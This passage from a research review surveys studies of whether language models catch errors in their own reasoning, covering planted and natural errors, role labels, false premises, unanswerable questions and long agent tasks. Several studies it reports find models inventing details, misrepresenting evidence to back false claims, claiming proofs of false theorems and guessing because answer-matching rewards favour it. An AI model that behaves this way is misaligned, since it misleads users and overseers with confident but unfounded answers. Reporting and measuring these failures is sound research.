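Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without training. It also brought several single-pass models close to their reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, compared with 90.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy for Qwen3-32B with thinking off rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% with thinking on.

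On these problems, then, adding the single word "Wait" produces most of the improvement that reasoning training does. But every reply in the experiment contained an error, so the results don't show how many right answers the word would have led models to change to wrong ones. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked their smallest model to reconsider its maths answers, it changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it fixed wrong ones.

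Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to train chatbots. In five ordinary training sets, the median example contained none of the words Tsui counted as signs of correction, such as "wait", "but" and "however", and about 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170 of these words. Some of the difference arises because longer texts contain more of them. A third reasoning set, s1K-1.1, had a median of zero. But s1.1-32B learned to write "Wait" from about 1,000 such examples, so the count may have missed the reasoning traces in that set.

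A training experiment gives better evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces that included corrections, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, so they are unlikely to have taught the model much arithmetic. On the grade-school problems, accuracy on errors in the model's own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Accuracy on the user's errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which makes the remaining blind spot look slightly smaller, because it is calculated from the ratio of the two accuracies. If accuracy on the user's errors had stayed at 65.2%, the remaining blind spot would be 44% instead of 35%.

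Tsui also examined the activations of two small models, which are the lists of numbers each layer produces as a model reads text. Tsui averaged the difference in activations between an error in the model's own reply and the same error in a user's message, then subtracted that average from the activations while the model processed its own error. At a moderate strength, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the grade-school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. So the model represents whose turn the error is in, and that representation affects whether it corrects the error. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, which suggests that it works in some other way.

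### Errors the models really made

Nearly all of this evidence concerns errors that researchers planted. Tsui also tested models on natural errors, and that result is a better guide to how models behave in use than the 64.5% figure.

The check used three small models' wrong answers to maths and factual questions. Each model saw its own wrong answers in a user's message, and the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Llama-3.1-8B had corrected 65.2% of the planted grade-school errors when they came from a user, but only 9.9% of its own 274 errors in one maths collection. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 89.5% and 6.4%.

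Difficulty explains part of this, because natural errors come from questions the model got wrong, and some of these were olympiad problems. Without the hardest problems, the models corrected 10.5% to 12.5% of their errors in that collection. Tsui treats the result as a lower bound on wasted ability, because a model might know how to fix an error and still fail to use that knowledge when a user presents the error. Even so, a model that handled its own text as it handles a user's would fix only about 4 to 11 of every 100 errors it now leaves, and some of those fixes would be lucky second attempts. For these small models, most natural errors seem to reflect a lack of ability. Larger models and reasoning models might do better, but the check didn't include any.

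Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, compared whether models flag planted errors and natural ones. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then cut solutions off just after the first error and checked whether the model flagged it. Some of these errors were planted, and others were made by a version of the same model trained only on clean solutions.

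On multiplication, Gemma-3 flagged 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 flagged 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of planted ones. Models often flagged a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again.

The planted errors closely resembled the models' own. For each model, at least 95% of a sample of its natural multiplication errors also appeared, digit for digit, among 10,000 errors generated by the planting program. The context was different, though. Suppose a solution contains the line 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252, where the correct sum is 96,252. If a researcher planted that line, the model may well get 96,252 when it redoes the sum, and the mismatch exposes the error. But if the model wrote the line itself, whatever caused the mistake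 is likely to cause it again, so the check misses the error.

This is probably why training on stored mistakes transfers so poorly to a model's own mistakes, as Kumar and colleagues also found. It also affects what we can conclude from tests with planted errors. These should be easier to notice than natural errors, so missing them indicates a real problem, but a model that catches them may still miss its own. Models can also sometimes tell that text was planted. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that some frontier models can partly distinguish inserted text from their own.

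### Changing the label on a wrong claim

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, removed one weakness of Tsui's design by giving the model a fresh chance to respond in every condition. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's own thoughts and let it continue. If it didn't correct the claim, they asked it to audit its reasoning. In the baseline condition, the claim appeared only in the model's thoughts. The other conditions added an identical copy labelled as a user's message, a calculator's result or an entry in the system's memory. Another language model then judged whether the response explicitly rejected the claim.

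The study covered nine models and three kinds of task, in 12 combinations with 30 tasks per condition. In ten of the combinations, at least one outside label produced a significant gain, of between 23 and 93 percentage points. These are the rates of explicit rejection for eight of them:

| Model and task | Own thoughts only | Copy as user message | Copy as tool result | Copy as memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
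| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 66.7% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning), maths | 53.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 83.3% |
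| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), maths | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

Repeating a claim draws attention to it, so the researchers also tried adding the copy to the model's own thoughts. For Qwen2.5-72B on maths, this raised the rate by 6.7 points, compared with 53.3 points for the memory label.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the role label largely determines whether a model flags an error, but in their control experiments with Qwen2.5-72B, the label's meaning seems to matter more than the formal role. Plain brackets around the copy, with no role attached, raised the rate at which the model flagged errors to 33.3%. A system message with a nonsense tag gave 30%, so the system role by itself added nothing to the effect of the brackets. The rate reached 70% only when the tag was the word "memory".

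The study measures whether a model flags the error, which is different from whether the error affects its answer. In the baseline condition, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right final answer in 76.7% of the maths trials and Llama in 70%, although Llama never flagged the wrong claim. Both models had usually recalculated the correct value without comment. None of the labels changed final accuracy significantly. With the memory label, Llama flagged 86.7% of the errors but got only 56.7% of the answers right. With the tool label, it flagged 3.3% and got 86.7% right.

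So the models often corrected the error without mentioning it. That is usually good enough for a maths question but riskier for an agent, because the false claim stays in the record and a later step may rely on it. The settings-file agent could find and edit the live file while its notes still named the leftover one.

The experiment also gives the model a lot of help, because the researchers know which claim is wrong and relabel only that one. A harness would first have to find it. They also didn't relabel any correct claims, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

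### Do reasoning models close the gap?

The baselines give mixed evidence. On the maths tasks, gpt-oss-20B flagged 76.7% of the errors in its own thoughts, more than any other model. Qwen3-30B flagged 53.3%, the same as Claude Sonnet 4 and less than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and it still gained 30 points from the memory label. In a small additional check, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim in every trial, with 10 to 13 trials per condition.

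Reasoning training therefore seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will flag its own errors. The samples are too small to conclude much more. Qwen3-30B's rate is 16 out of 30, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. Each model was also tested only on tasks where it had failed to correct the claim unprompted. The tasks therefore differed between models, and the baselines aren't strictly comparable.

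Tsui reports a clearer advantage for reasoning models, whose blind spot was small and sometimes negative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was trained on R1's traces, solved 91.6% of the grade-school problems when the error was in its own reply and 88.9% when it was in the user's message.

The same family of models does much worse when the planted text is part of a long deliberation. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested five R1-trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on maths, science and programming questions. They used four kinds of unhelpful thought:

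- Uninformative thoughts ramble without using any details of the problem.
- Irrelevant thoughts solve a completely different problem.
- Misdirecting thoughts solve a slightly altered version of the problem.
- Incorrect thoughts tackle the right problem but reach a wrong answer.

First, the researchers showed each model a problem and a thought and asked whether the thought was any good. Most of the models recognised the first three kinds with high accuracy, and the larger models did better. Then they put the same thoughts at the start of the model's own reasoning and let it continue. Accuracy fell with every kind of thought, by as much as 92% of its original level. Models that could recognise an irrelevant thought almost perfectly continued solving the wrong problem when that thought appeared to be their own.

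This may be a less striking example of an unused ability than it first appears, because the question in the recognition test specified what kind of fault to look for, such as a thought that solved a different problem. A model gets no such hint while it is deliberating.

The incorrect thoughts are the closest to ordinary errors because a smaller R1-trained model actually made them. All the models were bad at recognising these mistakes even when asked directly, much worse than they were at solving the same problems from scratch. This suggests that, with ordinary errors, models lack the ability to check as well as failing to act. The low correction rates on natural errors in Tsui's check are consistent with this.

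Larger models were no more resistant to short irrelevant thoughts, meaning the first tenth of the reasoning about a different problem. With these thoughts inserted, the smallest R1-trained model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. In two other families of reasoning models, larger models also did no better, or did worse. The larger models more often continued in line with the inserted text, which appeared to be their own. Training on text prediction arguably encourages this, and larger models are better at text prediction.

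Yang and colleagues also read 30 failures and 30 successes of the 70-billion-parameter model on these short thoughts. In 28 of the failures, the model continued the irrelevant reasoning. It reconsidered at least once in 29 of the failures, but it rechecked steps within the wrong problem and did not check whether it was solving the right one. In 16 of the successes, the model detected that it was solving the wrong problem. In another nine, it returned to the real question only when it wrote its final response, and the remaining five were lucky guesses.

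The settings-file agent would fail in the same way if it rechecked its edit in the leftover file.

An instruction to look for mistakes hardly changed the models' accuracy. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted thought raised it by 15 to 34 percentage points for incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting ones, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy on these. "Wait" had a much stronger effect in Tsui's experiments, probably because a single wrong solution to a school problem is easier to set aside than a full chain of reasoning that ends in a confident answer.

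The planted thoughts are unusual, since a model would rarely start thinking about photosynthesis when asked about polynomials. Yang and colleagues used them because it is difficult to find every mistake in a natural trace and to decide what counts as one. Their results show how strongly text in a model's own reasoning can influence it, but not how often natural errors mislead it that much.

### Accepting a correction and finding the error

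If models defended their own work, they would reject good corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using errors that models made naturally. Models wrote drafts that had to follow simple rules, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. When a program found that a draft broke a rule, the researchers offered an edit that the program had confirmed would fix it. The model that wrote the draft saw the edit in its original conversation, and a different model saw it in a new conversation.

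Across 85 drafts, authors rejected 15.3% of these good edits and fresh readers rejected 20.4%. The 5.1-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by authors to 2.7 points more. Of the 39 reasons authors gave for rejecting an edit, 38 were claimed flaws in the edit and one was a preference for the original.

The fresh readers came from other model families, some of which were much stricter than others, and this may have affected the comparison. The models were also mid-range, and the rules were simple. Still, the models that wrote the drafts showed no sign of resisting changes to them. The experiment gave them both the location of the error and its repair, so the difficulty in ordinary self-correction probably lies in finding the error and working out how to fix it.

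Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a new session helps a model find errors by planting 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts and having Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A review in a new session found 27.1% of the errors, and a single review in the original session found 28.3%. A second review in the original session found 22.7% and raised more false alarms. The new session therefore worked better than a second review in the original one, but its advantage over a single review there was too small to distinguish from chance on Song's combined measure of accuracy.

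The first version of Song's paper reported a clear gain over a single review. The revised version withdraws that claim, partly because most of the findings in one run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. The model missed over 70% of the planted errors in every condition, so changing the session doesn't solve the problem on its own. The true miss rate could be lower, because the automatic matching of comments to errors may have missed some valid comments.

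The format of the reasoning matters more, at least once the model knows its answer is wrong. Samanta and colleagues studied natural errors from eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. They had each model write its solution as separate steps, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction. When the answer was wrong, they told the model so and asked it to identify the first wrong step, then restarted the solution just before that step. For comparison, they joined the same steps into running text and asked the model to quote the passage where it went wrong.

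Depending on the model, the models found an error-free restart point in 36% to 90% of cases with separate steps and in 17% to 67% with running text. Since the errors were the same in both conditions, some of the failures to locate them in running text must come from the format rather than from missing knowledge. This qualifies the poor results that Tyen and colleagues reported for error location.

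A model can get an error-free restart point by marking too early a step as the error, and one that always marked the first step would score 100%. But the larger models often picked the exact step, so marking steps too early doesn't fully explain their scores. The reference answers came from three Claude models, which all agreed 68% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Restarts from error-free points succeeded 2.7 times as often as restarts that kept an error, though the problems on which a model can locate its error are probably also easier to solve.

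The gains were much smaller when the models were not told which answers were wrong. The models fixed 10.8% of their wrong answers and spoiled 3.9% of their right ones, so the procedure helps only when initial accuracy is below about 73%. They also became worse at recognising right answers over repeated rounds. Samanta and colleagues conclude that judging whether an answer is right remains the bottleneck. The two gpt-oss models, which had reasoning training, judged their answers more reliably. They also gained the most from an improved version of the method that passed the model's diagnosis to its next attempt.

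A model that checks an agent's record one step at a time could miss an error, even though having separate steps should make errors easier to locate. The steps are often actions rather than claims that can be true or false, and the record may not include the assumptions behind them. For example, an agent might open a settings file in an old folder because it wrongly assumes that the program reads that file. The step "Opened the settings file in the old folder" is accurate, and the false assumption may not appear anywhere in the record.

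## Whether longer deliberation makes models give up a false assumption

A false assumption, like the settings-file agent's belief about which file was live, is a premise of the reasoning, and every later step can follow from it correctly. A slip, by contrast, is a mistake in a single step, such as a wrong sum. It doesn't follow from the earlier steps, so a model that redoes the step may well get a different result and detect the mismatch.

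Suppose a model's steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$ all rest on an assumption $A$, and the model checks whether each $s_k$ follows from $A$ and $s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}$. If the reasoning is valid, every check passes even when $A$ is false, and repeating the checks gives the same result, which looks like confirmation. To find the error, the model has to trace where $A$ came from and compare it with something else, such as the wording of the question or the result of a test.

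*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library with 50 books. Half are in English, 10% are in German and the rest are in Spanish, but another sentence gives the German share as 20%. A model that uses 10% gets 25 English books, 5 German and 20 Spanish. Its arithmetic is correct, so it can find the contradiction only by comparing the two sentences.

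The user supplied the false assumption in the library question, while the settings-file agent formed its own. A model can point out a supplied assumption or ask about it, but may also have reason to defer to the user. When the model formed the assumption itself, it has no user to defer to, but nothing in the prompt marks the assumption as doubtful. Most of the research is on supplied assumptions, probably because they are much easier to plant and score.

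### Questions with something missing

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, gave models 990 maths questions that lacked information needed for an answer. By their definition, a premise $P_i$ is missing if the question $Q$ has exactly one valid answer with the full set of premises $P$ but not without $P_i$:

$$|F(P, Q)| = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad |F(P \setminus \{P_i\}, Q)| \neq 1,$$

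where $F$ gives the set of answers that follow logically. The researchers made such questions in three ways:

- They generated formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"
- They attached the question from one school problem to the story from another.
- They deleted a necessary condition from a grade-school or competition problem.

These are some of the results for 582 grade-school problems with a condition deleted. A model counted as declining only if it identified the missing condition and then refused to answer or asked for it.

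| Model | Tokens, original question | Tokens, condition deleted | Declined when condition deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| s1.1-32B (reasoning) | 1,896 | 5,024 | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

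The reasoning models wrote roughly two to four times as much when the condition was missing, and most of them declined to answer less often than the single-pass models, whose responses were no longer than usual. The fairest comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and s1.1-32B, which is the same model with further training on reasoning traces. s1.1-32B declined about a third as often. But o1 declined slightly more often than any single-pass model, so reasoning training doesn't always have this effect. The single-pass models didn't do especially well either, since they answered about half the questions.

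Most of the traces did mention the gap. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o read the reasoning of four open models paragraph by paragraph. On the grade-school problems, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the question had an answer in 95.5% of its responses, on average by about the second paragraph, and s1.1-32B did so in all of its responses. The models then reread the question, guessed at what the user meant and tried one interpretation after another. R1 wrote "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per response, compared with about four times when the question was complete.

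Those rates of doubt are hard to interpret because they cover only the defective questions. If R1 also produced doubts about most sound questions, its doubts would carry little information and it would be sensible to ignore them. Kim and colleagues found that about three in four doubts in maths traces were false alarms. However, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to decline when it isn't. This suggests that at least some of the doubts were well founded.

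### Contradictions and false claims

In the study with the library question, Li and colleagues planted flaws in 1,200 maths problems of four kinds. The first kind contained contradictory conditions, and the second contained a false conclusion that a model could expose only by combining several conditions. The other two included a worked solution with mistakes, and the model had to continue the solution in one kind and answer a further question about it in the other. These mistakes are closer to slips in someone else's work than to false assumptions, but the overall rates combine all four kinds.

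| Model | Reported the flaw unprompted | Reported it when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 20.6% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 26.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 24.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 35.3% | 70.1% |

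Telling models to check the problem made a far larger difference than deliberation did. On the easiest problems, R1 averaged 956 tokens when the problem was sound and 2,590 when it was flawed, but only 1,014 when told to check the flawed version. Most models could evidently find many of the flaws, but tried to solve the problem unless told to check it. The study's measures don't count false alarms, however, so the instruction may also have led models to object to sound problems. They also count only flaws that a model reports. A model that notices the two German percentages and picks one without saying so gets no credit, which may partly explain o4-mini's 4%.

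Thinking raised the unprompted rate in the Qwen3 models, but R1 did much worse than DeepSeek-V3. Switching thinking on and off shows the effect of deliberation alone, because the model has had reasoning training either way, whereas comparing R1 with V3 shows the combined effect of training and deliberation. Reasoning training may make models more likely to answer, and deliberation may then partly reverse that effect.

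Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) made a larger comparison of models with reasoning on and off in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests ranging from neutral questions to demands for an article citing evidence for the claim. The table gives the share of responses that disagreed with a false claim or agreed with a true one, averaged over all the wordings.

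| Model | False claims rejected: less reasoning | False claims rejected: more reasoning | True claims accepted: less reasoning | True claims accepted: more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
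| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

"Less reasoning" means that reasoning was turned off for every model except GPT-5 Mini, which ran at its minimal setting. Every model rejected more false claims with more reasoning, but still failed to reject 26 to 42% of them. Part of Qwen3-8B's gain seems to come from disagreeing more in general, because it also accepted fewer true claims. GPT-OSS rejected more false claims and accepted more true ones. Reasoning also made the models less likely to stay neutral, even on claims that the evidence partly supports, where neutrality was the right response. GPT-OSS correctly stayed neutral on 25.7% of these claims without reasoning and 7.9% with it.

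The models had the most trouble rejecting false claims when the prompt demanded an article supporting them. With reasoning on, they failed to reject 37 to 70% of false claims presented this way. But someone who asks for such an article may want advocacy, so a model that writes one has not necessarily accepted the claim as true.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS or Qwen3-32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. In 82% of those uncertain cases, it then made small factual errors while collecting support for the claim and built its later reasoning on them. In 43% of all 240 responses, the model used evidence selectively or misrepresented it. The researchers suggest that factual questions give models weaker signals to backtrack than maths does. A wrong equation often leads to an impossible result, but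 an invented fact about vitamins can be consistent with the true facts around it.

### Why reasoning training might discourage abstaining

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, and combines 20 datasets. It compared two models trained on reasoning traces with the single-pass models they were built from. The reasoning versions were more accurate on answerable maths and science questions, but on average they declined unanswerable ones 24% less often, and they sometimes invented the missing information. Their traces expressed more uncertainty than their answers did, much as Fan and colleagues had found.

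Letting s1.1-32B reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention rate on unanswerable ones stayed flat in one dataset and fell in another. Results for o1 at different effort settings were mixed. The researchers cut the reasoning off at the token limit and forced an answer, which weakens the test. s1.1-32B averaged over 5,000 tokens on Fan and colleagues' defective school problems, so the limit probably interrupted it often, and some interrupted traces might otherwise have ended in abstention.

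The most likely cause is the reward, which usually depends on matching a known answer. Answering "this question has no answer" scores zero even when giving up is reasonable, while a lucky guess gets the full reward, so training makes refusals less likely.

Kirichenko and colleagues found some direct support for this in Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers released copies from each stage of training. The earlier stages mostly made the models better at abstaining, but the final stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, made them worse. Models can also pick up the habit easily by imitation. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a small single-pass model on just 50 of R1's responses to undefined formulas, and it then wrote longer answers and declined less often.

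Agents can also answer too readily. *CausalDS* (2026) tests agents on data-science problems, including some where the data can't determine whether one thing causes another. Across twelve models, 59% of the reasoning failures involved claiming that the data could determine a causal effect when they couldn't. Another 19% involved declining to answer when an answer was available. GPT-6 Astra was the least likely to answer when it should have declined. The results show that the problem persists in 2026, but not whether more deliberation would reduce it.

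### Nonsense questions and false theorems

In 2026, Arena, a site that compares language models, published results from BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. The results cover 88 combinations of model and reasoning level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each clearly rejected at most 48%. According to Arena, more reasoning did not reliably help, and it lowered scores in most model families outside Anthropic's.

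The benchmark gives only partial credit to a model that points out a problem but still tries to help. Ashita Orbis' critique, *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the score therefore mixes the ability to spot nonsense with a tendency to refuse outright. More reasoning could lower the score by making a model try harder to find a sensible reading of the question, even if it notices the problem just as often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges. Even so, the gap between 91% and 48% suggests that developers can train models to reject bad questions.

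False theorems provide a cleaner test, because a claimed proof of a false statement is always wrong. *BrokenMath* (2025) asked models to prove altered versions of competition theorems, and none of the remedies it tried fully stopped them from producing false proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder successor, BrokenArXiv. Since August 2026, its statements have been conjectures and predictions that new research papers refute. The prompt asks the model to try to prove the statement. A response earns 3 points for saying that the statement is false, 2 for admitting that the proof is incomplete or that the model couldn't find one, 1 for proving something else without saying so, and 0 for claiming a proof. A model that always admitted it had no complete proof would score 66.7%.

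| Model | BrokenArXiv, August | BrokenArXiv, October | Ordinary research questions, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 80.2% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 77.8% | 79.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 39.8% | 83.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 58.0% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 38.3% |

The best models have improved quickly. When the benchmark began in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved false statements. On the August version, GPT-6 Astra made no such claim in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it couldn't prove the statement in the other 91. This is strong evidence that a reasoning model can resist a false premise that it can't refute.

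Skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee that a model will reject a false assumption. Gemini 4 Argon answered far more of the ordinary research questions than Kimi K3.1 Pro did, yet scored lower on the false statements. The benchmark also gives models computing tools and doesn't vary how long they deliberate, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from longer reasoning. One small experiment suggests that training matters more than length. Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers to questions built from older papers. Its accuracy at telling true statements from false ones rose by 10.6 percentage points, while its reasoning became much shorter.

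### Assumptions the model forms itself

In *TuringSpace*, the model forms the false belief itself while acting, so the test is closer to the case of the settings file. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built 125 spatial puzzles that a model solves in a web browser by clicking and dragging. In one, the model has to move other vehicles out of the way so that a red car can leave. The model sees a new screenshot after every action and can take up to 50 steps. People solve 94.1% of the puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra, the best model tested, solves 74.1%.

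The researchers studied how long reasoning affects a wrong belief by examining all 293 failed attempts by three open-weight reasoning models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B) on one version of each puzzle. They read a sample by hand and concluded that each failure came from one "decisive wrong belief", such as a misreading of the screen. Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled every attempt, and one researcher agreed with 92% of its labels in a sample of 50 attempts.

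In 68% of the attempts, the false belief appeared within the first two steps, when the median attempt had used only 18% of its thinking tokens. The reasoning contained some doubt about the belief at least once in 89.4% of the attempts, but only 7.5% had dropped it by the end. About 6.5% switched to the correct belief, almost all of them only when the screen showed that the puzzle had become unsolvable.

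In 58 attempts, the model worked out all or most of the correct solution, with some support from an observation or a calculation. In 36 of them, it still went back to its original belief. In one puzzle, for example, a model had to predict where a falling block would land. It calculated the right cell and stated it as its conclusion, but then submitted its first choice because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

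Three behaviours helped to keep wrong beliefs in place:

- In 74% of the failed attempts, the model reported a detail that wasn't in the screenshot, which made the screenshot seem to fit its belief.
- In 66%, it relied on an imagined rule about how such puzzles usually work.
- In 55%, it submitted an answer while unsure, expecting feedback and another chance.

All three were more common in the 36 attempts where the model found the right solution but rejected it (86%, 89% and 81%) than in the 31 where it never questioned its belief (55%, 16% and 32%). They were also more common in longer reasoning. The share of attempts with an invented detail rose from 58% in the shortest quarter to 85% in the longest.

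Ding and colleagues conclude that models use long reasoning to defend a wrong belief instead of checking it. That may be right for many of these attempts, but the link between length and errors is weak evidence for it. A longer trace has more places where at least one invented detail could appear, and harder puzzles probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

The 7.5% figure is also easy to misread because the sample contains only failures. If a model formed a wrong belief but dropped it in time to solve the puzzle, the attempt was a success and nobody labelled it. A model could correct nine in ten of its wrong beliefs and still appear never to correct any, if all its failures came from the remaining tenth.

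These three models made 375 attempts in total, and 82 succeeded. Even if every success had begun with a wrong belief that the model later dropped, the models would have given up their wrong beliefs in 104 of 375 attempts, or 28%. The true share is therefore probably between 7.5% and 28%, which is low either way.

### How more reasoning can still raise success

In the same study, Ding and colleagues ran four proprietary models on all 125 puzzles at every reasoning setting.

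| Model | Solved at lowest effort | Solved at highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.6% | 74.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 28.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.2% | 83.2% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 56 more puzzles, which cut its failures by nearly two thirds. The fourth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved between 29.6% and 33.6% of the puzzles at every setting.

These gains can be consistent with the finding that reasoning rarely makes a model give up a wrong belief. The comparison didn't include any of the three open-weight models whose failures the researchers labelled, and those models may be worse at revising their beliefs. More reasoning can also raise the success rate without making a model better at giving up a belief it has already formed.

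Success rates and a sample of failures can't distinguish a model that corrects more of its false assumptions from one that makes fewer. Suppose a model at low effort misreads 70 of 100 puzzles, never corrects a misreading, and solves the other 30. At high effort, it might study the first screenshot more carefully, misread only 25, and solve 75 without correcting any misreadings. Or it might misread 70 as before but correct 45 of them before submitting, and also solve 75. In both cases, all 25 failures would involve misreadings that the model never corrected. Telling the two cases apart would require labelling the successful attempts too, which is difficult for proprietary models because outsiders can't read their full reasoning.

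Reasoning may help less when a model misreads what it sees. If it misreads a picture the same way each time it looks, rereading its own description of the picture won't correct the error. In *TuringSpace*, perception errors caused 57.1% of the labelled failures of the three strongest models. They caused 85 of 129 failures even in puzzles where the model could watch the scene change after each action. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks and found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning improved results far less on visual perception than on text.

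More reasoning effort can even make results worse. *CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out how physical systems behave from images. Raising the effort setting from low to high raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8.0%. Sol's score rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on a task about stress in transparent materials, although each of these figures comes from only ten trials. One explanation in the paper is that extra reasoning draws attention to more details of an image, and misread details then cause errors in later steps.

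How much a model deliberates is also a poor guide to how well it will do. At medium effort in *TuringSpace*, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3, which has no medium setting and ran at high, used 24,015 and solved 32% of the puzzles. Across ten models, those that thought more tended to solve fewer. The better models did increase their thinking more on hard puzzles, with Astra using 2.3 times as many tokens on the hardest quarter as on the easiest. Ding and colleagues take this to mean that strong models can identify which puzzles need more thought. It could equally mean that strong models finish the easy puzzles quickly, while weaker ones struggle with all of them.

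## Whether mistakes build up over a long task, with and without reasoning

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right can still fail most long tasks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument about language models in a debate in March 2023, with a slide declaring that "autoregressive" models, which write one token at a time, are "doomed". The argument has three premises:

1. Every step has the same chance of going wrong.
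2. The steps are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next.
3. The model never recovers, so a single mistake spoils the whole result.

If $p$ is the chance of getting a step right, the chance of getting through $t$ steps is $p^t$, which falls towards zero however close $p$ is to 1. Setting $p^t$ equal to a target success rate $s$ gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

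$$H = \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}.$$

With a per-step success rate of $p = 0.99$, the chance of completing a task without a mistake falls to half at about 69 steps. To keep that chance at 99%, the task can be only one step long.

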